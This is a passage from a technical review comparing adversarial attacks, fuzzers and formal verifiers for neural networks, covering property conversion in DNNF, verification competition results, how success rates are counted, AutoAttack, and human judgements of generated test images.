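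- **Equivalence.** Two networks give the same output, or nearly the same, on every input in the region. Developers can use this to check that a network still behaves as before after they have rounded its weights or removed some of its connections.

Shriver and colleagues surveyed 17 sets of properties that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verifiers. Their table adds up to 6,631 properties, of which 6,099 (92 per cent) are local robustness properties. Only four are global, all of them reachability properties. Most published evidence about verifiers therefore concerns local robustness, which attacks can also test.

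### What the tools can express

In the table, DNNF is the tool Shriver and colleagues built so that attacks could check other properties. MIPVerify and ReluDiff are verifiers. "Global robustness" means the version defined over pairs of inputs.

| Tool | Local robustness | Global robustness | Reachability | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | Yes | No | No | No |
| DLFuzz | Yes, but with no firm budget | No | No | No |
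| DeepHunter | Yes, for its own transformations | No | No | No |
| DeepConcolic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Batch fuzzer | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepXplore, DAEGEN | No | No | No | Yes, searching from a seed |
| TensorFuzz | With custom code | With custom code | With custom code | With custom code |
| MIPVerify | Yes | No | No | No |
| ReluDiff | No | No | No | Yes, for fully connected networks |
| DNNF with an attack | Yes | In the method, not the software | Yes | Yes |

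Attacks can check only a limited range of properties because they work by moving an input away from its label or towards another one. Fuzzers such as TensorFuzz can check a wider range, but the user has to write an oracle and a mutation rule for each new kind of property. DeepXplore can check only properties that involve a second network.

Verifiers have often been just as restrictive. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a tool that translates problems for 13 verifiers. It lists two, Reluplex and Neurify, whose properties are written into the program itself. In the paper's example, if a clothing classifier labels an image as a coat, its score for "pullover" must be no lower than its score for "sneaker". To check this with Neurify, a user would have to write new code and recompile the verifier, and MIPVerify can't check it without help. By converting properties and simplifying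 networks, DNNV raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 per cent.

### DLFuzz and the steering images

A network's type of output can rule out a tool even when the property is familiar. Matos Júnior and colleagues wanted to compare DAEGEN with DeepXplore and DLFuzz on Driving, a set of 5,614 images from a car's camera, each labelled with a steering angle. They report that DLFuzz "cannot handle the Driving dataset as is", and they chose not to change its code. DLFuzz therefore has no result for the Driving networks, which doesn't mean that it searched them and found no adversarial examples.

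They don't give a cause. Judging from how DLFuzz works, it probably failed because both its search and its oracle need classes. A steering network outputs a single angle, so it has no runner-up classes for the search to raise and no predicted class to change. An incompatible file or image format could also explain the failure.

DeepXplore and DAEGEN did run on these networks, because they can compare one network's steering angle with another's. But they need a threshold for how large a difference counts as a disagreement. In Matos Júnior and colleagues' example, both networks steer about 0.19 degrees to the right on the original image, but their outputs differ in later decimal places. If any difference counted, the tools would record a success on the unchanged image. The difference of 0.21 on the changed image is a fault only if it exceeds what someone has decided the car can tolerate.

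### Turning a property into a two-class problem

DNNF can check properties that combine linear inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs with "and", "or" and "not". It adds layers to the network so that a violation of the property becomes a change of class. Existing attacks can already search for such changes, so DNNF doesn't need a new search for each property.

Shriver and colleagues explain the method with DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. Its input is a greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels, and its outputs are a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property is that, for every possible image, if P is at most 0.1, then S lies between −5 and 5 degrees. DNNF proceeds as follows:

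1. Negate the property, to get a description of the violations: P ≤ 0.1, and either S < −5 or S > 5.
2. Split this into cases that contain only "and". Here there are two, a low P with S < −5 and a low P with S > 5. Each case becomes a separate problem.
3. Write every inequality with "≤" and a constant on the right. S > 5 becomes −S < −5, and DNNF then replaces −5 with the next lower number that the computer can represent. Without that adjustment, an angle of exactly 5 degrees would count as a violation.
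4. Put a prefix in front of the network, a single layer that converts numbers between 0 and 1 into the allowed range for each input. If a pixel may lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the prefix computes 0.1 + 0.2z, with z between 0 and 1. DroNet's pixels already range from 0 to 1, so its prefix changes nothing.
5. Add a suffix of two layers after the network. The first has one ReLU neuron for each inequality, which outputs 0 if the inequality holds and otherwise the amount by which it fails. The second layer has two outputs, the sum of those neurons (class 0, "no violation") and a constant 0 (class 1, "violation").
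6. Run an attack on the enlarged network, looking for an input on which the sum is no greater than 0.

For a sharp turn to positive angles, the neurons compute ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(5 − S), leaving out the tiny adjustment from step 3.

| P | S, in degrees | ReLU(P − 0.1) | ReLU(5 − S) | Sum | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 0.30 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
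| 0.30 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | No |

In the third row the drone turns sharply, but the property allows this because the drone also predicts a collision. An attack can use the sum to measure how far an image is from a violation, and the sum's gradient to find which pixels to change. But the sum mixes units, so a gap of 0.2 in the probability adds only a tenth as much as a gap of 2 degrees in the angle, even if the probability is harder to change.

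A sum of ReLU outputs can't be negative, so class 1 can tie with class 0 but never score higher. A tool that ignores ties would therefore miss every violation. Shriver and colleagues ran TensorFuzz on the converted problems with an oracle that counts ties as violations. They needed only one oracle because every converted problem has the same form.

The original property provably holds exactly when all the converted ones do. A violation of any converted property is therefore enough to show that the original fails, and passing that violation through the prefix recovers the original input. Ordinary local robustness can be converted too. With ten digits, it fails if at least one of the nine other classes scores as high as the correct one, which gives nine cases. For equivalence, DNNF joins the two networks side by side into one and puts the suffix after both. It also copies the input values to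 the end of the network, so a property can relate outputs to inputs. The DNNV documentation page *Property Reduction* describes a variant for verifiers that check limits on outputs, which requires the sum to stay above 0.

The method covers all the properties in 16 of the 17 surveyed sets. The remaining set describes a cruise control system's behaviour over time, which would require copying the network once for each time step. The software covers only 13 sets completely, because it accepts a separate range for each input value but no condition that links several values. This excludes L1 budgets, uniform changes in brightness, and limits on the distance between two variable inputs, which global robustness needs.

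### What falsifiers and verifiers found in an hour

Shriver and colleagues gave each method an hour per problem, with up to eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The falsifiers were TensorFuzz and five attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, and the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM takes repeated small steps, as PGD does, but without a random start. PGD could restart until the hour was up, while the other attacks had one try each. The main verifiers were Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and ERAN.

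ACAS Xu is a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. Verifiers did well on these networks, and Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers. However, the falsifiers found three violations that no verifier found. TensorFuzz was the best falsifier.

The results were very different on DAVE, a steering network with 30,000 inputs. Shriver and colleagues checked the same 50 reachability properties on the original network, which has 82,669 neurons, and on a smaller version with 10,277.

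| Method | Violations found, out of 100 problems |
|---|---|
| All falsifiers together | 82 |
| BIM | 74 |
| PGD | 73 |
| FGSM | 69 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 |
| All verifiers together | 33 |

The 82 violations that the falsifiers found included all 33 that the verifiers found. Shriver and colleagues suspect that TensorFuzz failed because the networks had so many inputs, which is consistent with random noise becoming less effective as the number of inputs grows. But the number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether TensorFuzz succeeds. On MNIST networks with 784 inputs, TensorFuzz, PGD and BIM each found violations of all 20 global properties in a set, while the verifiers found violations of 17. Each property requires the scores of two classes to be closer to each other than either is to the score of a third class, for every possible image. If a random image favours none of the three classes,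 the required pair is the closest only a third of the time, so random search should find violations easily.

All 33 of the verifiers' violations on DAVE came from Neurify on the smaller network. On the larger one, Neurify ran out of memory and Planet ran out of time on every property. Reluplex couldn't run on either version because it doesn't support convolutional layers. ERAN's method can only prove properties, so it couldn't find violations. The comparison of 82 with 33 is therefore mostly between six falsifiers and one verifier.

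The falsifiers' median time to find a violation hardly changed between the two networks, from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. But DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller network and none on the larger one, which Shriver and colleagues suspect was due to its default settings.

DroNet is larger still, with over 475,000 neurons. PGD and BIM found violations of all ten of its properties, and the verifiers found none. The verifiers didn't support DroNet's residual blocks, in which a layer's input skips ahead and joins a later output, so their failure is little evidence of how they handle large networks. The larger DAVE network is better evidence of a size limit, since Neurify did start checking it.

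No verifier could run on the last benchmark, which has 291 equivalence properties for two CIFAR-10 networks. The larger network has over 588,000 neurons. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other method did. Shriver and colleagues recommend running many falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation. They also recommend running verifiers alongside the falsifiers, because only verifiers can show that a property holds.

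### Why a violation need not be an adversarial example

In DNNF, every property violation looks like a successful attack because the enlarged network's class changes from 0 to 1. This class indicates whether the input violates the property, not what the image shows. Whether the input is an adversarial example for the original network depends on the property the user started with.

The DroNet properties allow any image as input. The search has no labelled seed from which to measure distance, and the violating image may look like static rather than anything a camera would record. The DAVE properties keep the input near a given image, but the networks output steering angles, so a violation is an angle outside its limits rather than a change of class. An equivalence violation, like a result from DeepXplore, doesn't show which network is wrong. Only a violation of local robustness meets the standard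 definition of an adversarial example, provided the seed is correctly classified and the budget is small enough for its label to still apply.

A violation can still be a serious fault. If a designer has promised that a drone will never turn by more than 5 degrees on a clear path, one image of a clear path that makes it turn further disproves the promise. How much the violation matters in practice depends on whether the drone could ever see something like that image, and neither the attack nor the property shows whether it could.

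### Wider properties and stronger verifiers since 2021

Much of what DNNF did by adding layers can now go directly into the specification. Most verifiers share a specification language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as limited in what it could express and lacking a precise syntax and meaning. The new version defines both precisely and has a more expressive query language.

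*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did on 30 benchmarks. The proposers of several benchmarks had to work around the limits of version 1.0 of the language. One benchmark compares an aircraft controller's output with a linear formula of its inputs. Version 1.0 couldn't express this, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, much as DNNF does. Another checks whether predictions for a power grid obey physical limits. Its proposers built the calculation of those limits into the network because the language had no sines or cosines.

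Version 2.0 allows several networks in one property, and four benchmarks exist only in that version. One checks monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks, meaning that an output must move in a fixed direction as an input rises. Four tools found violations in all 50 cases. Another benchmark, judging by its name, compares equivalent ACAS Xu networks. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all of that benchmark's 50 cases, proving 46 and finding violations in four.

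The competition also includes physical systems controlled by a network, whose behaviour must be checked over time. The cersyve benchmark uses a safety certificate, a second network that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier checks that no state in the set breaks the safety rules and that no single step takes the system out of the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely, so the verifier only has to examine one step. The conditions cover the whole state space, which has two to six dimensions. Three tools solved all 12 instances.

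Other benchmarks replace pixel changes with changes that are meaningful to people. One puts an image generator in front of the network under test, so that the inputs are the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. The property is that the network's estimate of the distance must be close to the distance given to the generator. Another benchmark uses a generator to shear handwritten digits. These properties partly address the complaint that small norms miss realistic failures, but a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

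Verifiers now handle much larger networks than in 2021. On VGG16, which has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. It also supports residual connections, which prevented the older verifiers from running on DroNet. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On much smaller networks that were trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left up to 14.33 per cent of local robustness problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

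Attacks can still find violations with little computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. It found 1,007 violations in the main track, 85 per cent of α,β-CROWN's 1,182. However, 662 of these came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, where α,β-CROWN also found 662. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. The gap was widest on a benchmark whose designers had made counterexamples hard for attacks such as PGD to find. There, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

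The organisers check each reported violation by running the network on the reported input. The input must meet its conditions exactly, but the output can miss its conditions by up to 0.0001 and still earn full points. This tolerance matters near a boundary. On a cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while two other tools reported 17 violations. They must have contradicted at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs, yet no tool lost points, presumably because the extra violation fell within the tolerance. Agate, a new tool by Shriver that builds on DNNF's conversion, had a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, and it scored zero.

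A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 robustness problems for vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No one found a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the problems where a long PGD search had found one, so a false proof would be hard to expose. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

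## How should success be counted?

The verification competition counts solved problems, so the score has a fixed maximum. A fuzzer like DeepHunter counts every mutant that changes class, and that number can grow for as long as the tool runs. Both counts are valid, but a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What each count rewards

Developers of these tools mostly report one of four figures:

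- Seeds broken, the share of starting images for which the tool finds at least one adversarial example. This rewards a tool for succeeding on many different images, and a second success on the same seed adds nothing.
- The share of generated tests that are adversarial, as for DeepConcolic. This rewards a tool for generating few tests that fail, and it depends on what the developer calls a test. PGD may compute 100 images on the way to one adversarial example, which gives a share of 1 per cent or 100 per cent.
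- The total found within a time limit. This rewards speed, and it also rewards returning to seeds that break easily. The batch fuzzer's total on TinyImageNet, for example, doesn't show how many of the 199 specifications it broke.
- Properties violated, as for DNNF. Each property counts once, so with one local robustness property per correctly classified seed, this is the same as seeds broken. With other properties, the total depends on the mix.

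The success rate used here is the first of these, restricted to seeds that the network classifies correctly. Let S be the set of those seeds, and let d(x) be the distance from seed x to the nearest adversarial example that the tool found for it, or infinity if it found none. Then

success rate at ε = (number of seeds x in S with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of seeds in S).

Seeds on which the tool crashes or runs out of time stay in the denominator.

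Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and two tools use those 90 as seeds. Tool A reports 400 inputs from 20 seeds, and tool B reports 70 inputs from 70 seeds. A tester then measures each input's distance from its seed and discards the inputs that exceed the distance budget.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs reported | 400 | 70 |
| Seeds they came from | 20 | 70 |
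| Inputs within the budget | 120 | 63 |
| Seeds they came from | 12 | 63 |
| Share of reported inputs within the budget | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate | 13.3% | 70% |

A leads on the raw count, 400 to 70, but B has the higher success rate, 70 per cent to 13.3 per cent. A still has more inputs after the distance check, 120 to 63, but they come from only 12 images, about ten each, and many of them may be near copies. Someone collecting pictures to retrain the network might still prefer A's larger set, but B is far ahead on how much of the test set it can break.

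Research on defences uses other denominators. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. For tool B this is 27 of 100, or 0.9 × (1 − 0.7). *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, also divides by the whole dataset, but counts an image that the network already misclassifies as a success at distance zero. By this formula B scores 73 per cent, A scores 22 per cent, and a tool that does nothing scores 10 per cent. The difference is small for accurate networks but grows as accuracy falls. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes in a footnote that papers differ on whether the network must classify the original image correctly.

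Some testers report only the network's accuracy on changed images. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed MNIST digits and gave the accuracy for each setting, starting from 99.26 per cent on the unchanged test set. Accuracy is hard to convert into a success rate. If each digit gets one random rotation, a digit that the network misclassifies only at 17 degrees will usually pass, although a search over angles would have found the failure. A change can also lead the network to classify correctly an image it used to get wrong, which offsets a new error in the accuracy figure.

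### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Even with one formula, two success rates are comparable only if the tools faced the same task under the same limits.

- Network weights. Two networks with the same design and accuracy can differ in how easily they break. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had some tools that needed TensorFlow and others that needed PyTorch, so they rebuilt each network in the second library and copied the weights across.
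- Seeds. Some images lie much closer to a class boundary than others, so a tool that gets easier images will look better.
- Norm and budget. An attack designed for L2 makes poor use of an L-infinity budget, and a larger budget can only help.
- Pixel scaling. On a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is only 0.15 of the range, half as much as on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Time or queries. AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (which compute the output) and backward passes (which compute the gradient) alike. Limiting the number of steps isn't enough, since one step may take several passes. Solver-based tools spend most of their time outside the network, so for them a time limit on the same machine makes more sense.
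- Restarts. Ten random starts give an attack ten chances, and they also use up ten times as many queries.
- Stopping rule. A tool that stops at its first success saves time but may report a larger distance than it could have reached. AttackBench keeps the best image an attack found, whereas many attack libraries return the last one.

Mistakes in choosing the seeds can be hard to spot. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, reviewed DEEPSEC's comparison of many attacks and defences, which had appeared that year. One table in the comparison gave a one-step attack called LLC a success rate of 39 per cent against a defended network, and gave ILLC, the stronger iterative version, 16.3 per cent. But the DEEPSEC researchers had tried LLC only on the 134 images, out of 1,000, that had already fooled an undefended network, while ILLC's figure covered all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded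 on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. If the other 866 images count as failures, LLC's rate is about 5 per cent.

Success rates also vary by chance. When Carlini ran the DEEPSEC code for FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two single runs of such an attack has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a ten-point lead in one run would be very weak evidence that one method is better. Testing on a limited number of seeds adds further uncertainty. If the 90 seeds in the example are a random sample, B's 70 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way.

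### Success as a curve over budgets

The ranking of two tools can depend on the budget ε. Suppose that tool C breaks 45 of 90 seeds within 0.1 and 60 within 0.3, while tool D breaks 18 and 81. C leads by 50 per cent to 20 at 0.1, but D leads by 90 per cent to 67 at 0.3. A paper that reports only one budget can show either tool ahead, and readers can't tell whether the author chose the budget before or after seeing the results.

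Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the budget. The curve can also show that an attack is broken. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Yet DEEPSEC reported an MNIST attack that succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. The rate should also eventually reach 100 per cent, because an attack with no limit on distance can replace the seed with an image of another class. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a success rate still under 50 per cent at that distance suggests that the attack is faulty.

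A tool that looks for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run. With PGD, the tester has to repeat the attack at several budgets or search for the smallest working budget for each seed. Six rounds of halving narrow a search range of 0 to 0.5 to a width of less than 0.01.

AttackBench turns the curve into a score called optimality. It first combines all the tested attacks by taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. It then plots robust accuracy against the budget, up to the point ε₀ where this combined attack has broken everything, and computes

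optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the combined attack's curve),

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unchanged images. With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.4, ρε₀ is 0.36. If the areas are 0.18 for one attack and 0.12 for the combination, its optimality is 0.18/0.24, or 75 per cent.

Attacks with similar success rates at a single large budget can differ greatly in optimality. On CIFAR-10, with no upper limit on L-infinity distance, FGSM succeeded on 97.6 per cent of images and the best attack, a version of PGD, on 100 per cent, but their optimality scores were 62.9 and 97.6 per cent. FGSM nearly always found an adversarial example, but much further from the seed than necessary. Optimality is still relative to the attacks in the combination, which are all gradient-based, so adding a better attack could lower every existing score.

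### Weak baselines, and AutoAttack as a remedy

Papers usually compare a new tool with an older attack, and the easiest way to make the new tool look good is to run the older attack badly, which can happen by accident. On one MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4 per cent for FGSM, while Carlini got 66 per cent on the same network with a fresh implementation. A new tool with a 50 per cent success rate would do much better than the first FGSM result but worse than the second.

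Well-known code libraries have the same problem. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that Auto-PGD (APGD), an improved PGD, had an optimality of 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in L1 when they used its original code, but 26 per cent in a library called ART. ART restarted the attack five times by default and ran out of queries before it had tried smaller budgets. The original code isn't always the safe choice either. On ImageNet in L-infinity it scored 39.1 per cent, against 97 per cent for another library, which used a different loss by default. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, repeat the warning and advise people to audit an implementation before relying on it. (The success formula they print tests the network's answer on the original image instead of the changed one, presumably a slip.)

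A tester can catch many of these faults without a second implementation. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises, which would mean the attack had stopped too early. They also suggest checking that an iterative attack beats a one-step attack, and that random noise doesn't find examples the attack missed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct check, which turns the original network into a two-class problem where adversarial examples always exist. An attack that finds none must be too weak.

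AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, removes most of the tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method, with 5,000 queries.

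APGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then more often. APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

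The new loss fixes a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose the logits are 9 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the others. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but the correct class's score becomes 1 to within rounding error, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost all the gradient was zero, and simply dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Their loss is

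−(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

which is −5/8 in the example whatever the scale.

On 43 networks, the most successful ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent, and APGD with the new loss left 48.53 per cent. The choice of step size and loss can therefore lower measured robust accuracy by about six points on average, without any new idea about testing. The full AutoAttack ran on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10 per cent.

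Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, and later use fits that description. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the RobustBench leaderboard, which then covered more than 120 defences. The leaderboard listed accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, in case another attack had done better. AutoAttack was still in use in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* called it a popular benchmark and ran it on 1,024 images at several L-infinity budgets.

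For image classifiers, a new testing tool should at least be compared with AutoAttack, using the same seeds and budget. But AutoAttack's new loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four, so neither works on a steering network or on the two-class networks that DNNF builds. For those networks, the tester has to tune PGD by hand.

### How many results do people accept?

None of these counts measures whether the seed's label still applies, so Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge. They ran five generators, including DLFuzz and a version of DeepXplore adapted to test one network, on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset, from seeds labelled 5, and 20 for ImageNet, from seeds labelled "pizza". The other three tools change pixels only indirectly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change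 values inside a generative model, a network that produces images, and DeepJanus redraws a digit from altered curves.

An image is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the task, for example as some digit. Two people from a pool of 220 looked at each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. The label figures below are shares of the valid images only, so the final column multiplies the validity and label figures.

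| Dataset and tool | Valid | Label kept, among valid | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
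| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DLFuzz's results on MNIST and ImageNet agree with its developers' inspection, which found no changed labels. On SVHN, half of DLFuzz's valid images no longer looked like a 5, even though the tool makes small changes. This may be partly because SVHN photographs are small and sometimes show neighbouring digits. For every tool, people disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter or more of the SVHN images. The study also used a single starting class per dataset, and 20 images per tool is very few for ImageNet.

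Sinvad's SVHN images show why a successful test image should keep its original digit as well as be valid. People judged 90 per cent of the images to be valid house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those still showed the original digit. In most of the rest, the generator had produced a different digit, which the network may well have classified correctly.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and rejects an image that the network rebuilds badly. Neither checks the label. The validators accepted 84 per cent of the images overall and matched people's judgements 78 per cent of the time. SelfOracle, the better validator, matched them on 83 per cent of the MNIST images and 76 per cent of the SVHN images. Accepting every image would have done better, at about 96 and 81 per cent, because people judged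 so many images valid. Both validators rejected most of DeepXplore's MNIST images because the backgrounds weren't fully black, which people didn't mind.

Newer generators depend even more on human judgement. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative model on five tasks, with 364 human assessors. Simple models were good enough for MNIST. On harder tasks, diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, produced up to 80 per cent more valid images with the right label. That figure is the largest relative gain, not the share of images that people accepted. The diffusion model also starts from random noise and a text prompt, so there is no test image to measure a distance from.

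When a tool produces too many images to inspect, testers take a sample. In *DiffGAN* (2024), a study of a differential testing tool, experts judged a sample from each tool, and the researchers multiplied the share judged valid by the tool's average number of images per run. This corrects a raw count but doesn't turn it into a success rate. If half of tool A's 400 inputs were valid, the estimate would be 200 valid inputs, but they would still come from at most 20 seeds. To correct a success rate, people need to see at least one image for every broken seed. Tool B broke 63 out of 90 seeds, or 70 per cent. If people rejected its only image for six of those seeds, its rate would fall to 57 out of 90, or 63.3 per cent.

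## How do success rates compare on the same networks?

Several groups have compared testing tools on the same networks, but none of the comparisons here reports the share of correctly classified seeds from which each tool found an adversarial example within a common budget. Most report the total number of inputs found, or a success rate with no shared limit on distance. Some of the published margins shrink or reverse when successes are counted differently.

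### Batch fuzzing against a sequential fuzzer

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026) has the newest comparison. It uses six networks with 0.9 to 3.81 million weights. Three classify traffic signs, two classify CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) and one classifies TinyImageNet. Each traffic-sign network had 14 or 15 specifications, the two CIFAR-100 networks had 199 in total, and the TinyImageNet network had 199.

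The batch fuzzer had one minute per network to test all of that network's specifications. The only method it was compared with, a stand-in for DeepHunter that tests one input at a time, had one minute per specification, or 3 hours and 19 minutes on each of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, stand-in | 19,229 | 14,562 | 16,890 |
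| Violations, batch fuzzer with one shared step size | 73,316 | 60,242 | 23,125 |
| Violations, batch fuzzer with a step size per pixel | 75,208 | 61,527 | 25,274 |
| Seconds to first violation, stand-in | 60.12 | 60.14 | 60.18 |
| Seconds to first violation, batch fuzzer with a step size per pixel | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.09 |

The paper's headline figure is four times as many violations. The ratio is close to that on the traffic signs (3.9) and CIFAR-100 (4.2), but only 1.5 on TinyImageNet.

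The traffic-sign ratio is also doubtful. A second table in the paper puts the batch fuzzer's lead after an hour at 34,586 violations. If the batch fuzzer finished with 75,208, the stand-in must have had about 40,600 by then, more than twice the 19,229 in the main results. The ratio would then be 1.9. According to the paper's text, the stand-in eventually catches up on the traffic signs, but neither table supports this.

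The stand-in's recorded times to the first violation are just over 60 seconds on all three datasets, probably because it logged violations only at the end of each 60-second run. On TinyImageNet, it generated nearly 11 mutants a second, and about one in eight was a violation, so it should have found one within a few seconds unless the first specification was unusually hard.

For the batch fuzzer, the violation count measures little more than speed. On the traffic signs, three minutes at 417.9 mutants a second gives about 75,220 mutants, and the paper reports 75,208 violations. On CIFAR-100, violations make up 98 per cent of the estimated mutants. A faster graphics card would raise these totals even if the fuzzer found violations from no additional seeds. Any seed that the network already misclassifies can also produce violations from the first round. The paper doesn't report how many seeds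 the networks classified correctly or how wide the pixel bounds were.

A more careful experiment in the same paper varied only the batch size, with five runs for each setting. Every batch size above one found significantly more violations than a batch of one. But the number of violations per specification fell as the batch grew, because each specification got fewer rounds of mutation in the same minute. This is good evidence that batching helps, and also that very large batches are faster but search each specification less thoroughly.

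The researchers used a stand-in for DeepHunter because it has no official open-source code. They left out TensorFuzz, which is unmaintained and mutates inputs outside the graphics card's tensor operations. They also left out verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which they describe as limited "beyond shallow networks".

The reason given for leaving out verifiers is hard to reconcile with the 2026 verification competition, in which α,β-CROWN proved properties of VGG16. The most useful missing baseline is plain PGD, because comparing against it would have shown whether the queue and coverage guidance add anything to the fuzzer's gradient steps.

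### Patching against attacks and older testers

Khan and colleagues compared AIGENT, their patching tool, with a wider set of other tools. They report "defect detection", the share of images successfully attacked. Each cell below gives this rate, the L-infinity distance and the time per image.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGENT | 72.0%, 0.66, 1.7 s | 100%, 0.50, 12 s | 98.6%, 0.73, 35 s |
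| AIGENT, tuned for more successes | 91.4%, 0.80, 1.8 s | – | – |
| FGSM | 99.0%, 0.10, 0.07 s | 100%, 0.10, 0.08 s | 97.0%, 0.10, 0.4 s |
| AutoAttack | 98.4%, 0.30, 0.2 s | 57.6%, 0.03, 0.2 s | 42.3%, 0.10, 0.15 s |
| A black-box attack | 88.4%, 0.23, 0.07 s | 76.2%, 0.23, 0.08 s | 90.0%, 0.40, 0.3 s |
| Output Diversification (gradient-based) | – | 100%, 0.99, 27 s | 100%, 0.99, 53 s |
| DLFuzz | 92.4%, 0.39, 30 s | – | 92.0%, 0.60, 57 s |
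| DeepXplore | 45.7%, 1.00, 12 s | – | 59.1%, 0.51, 84 s |

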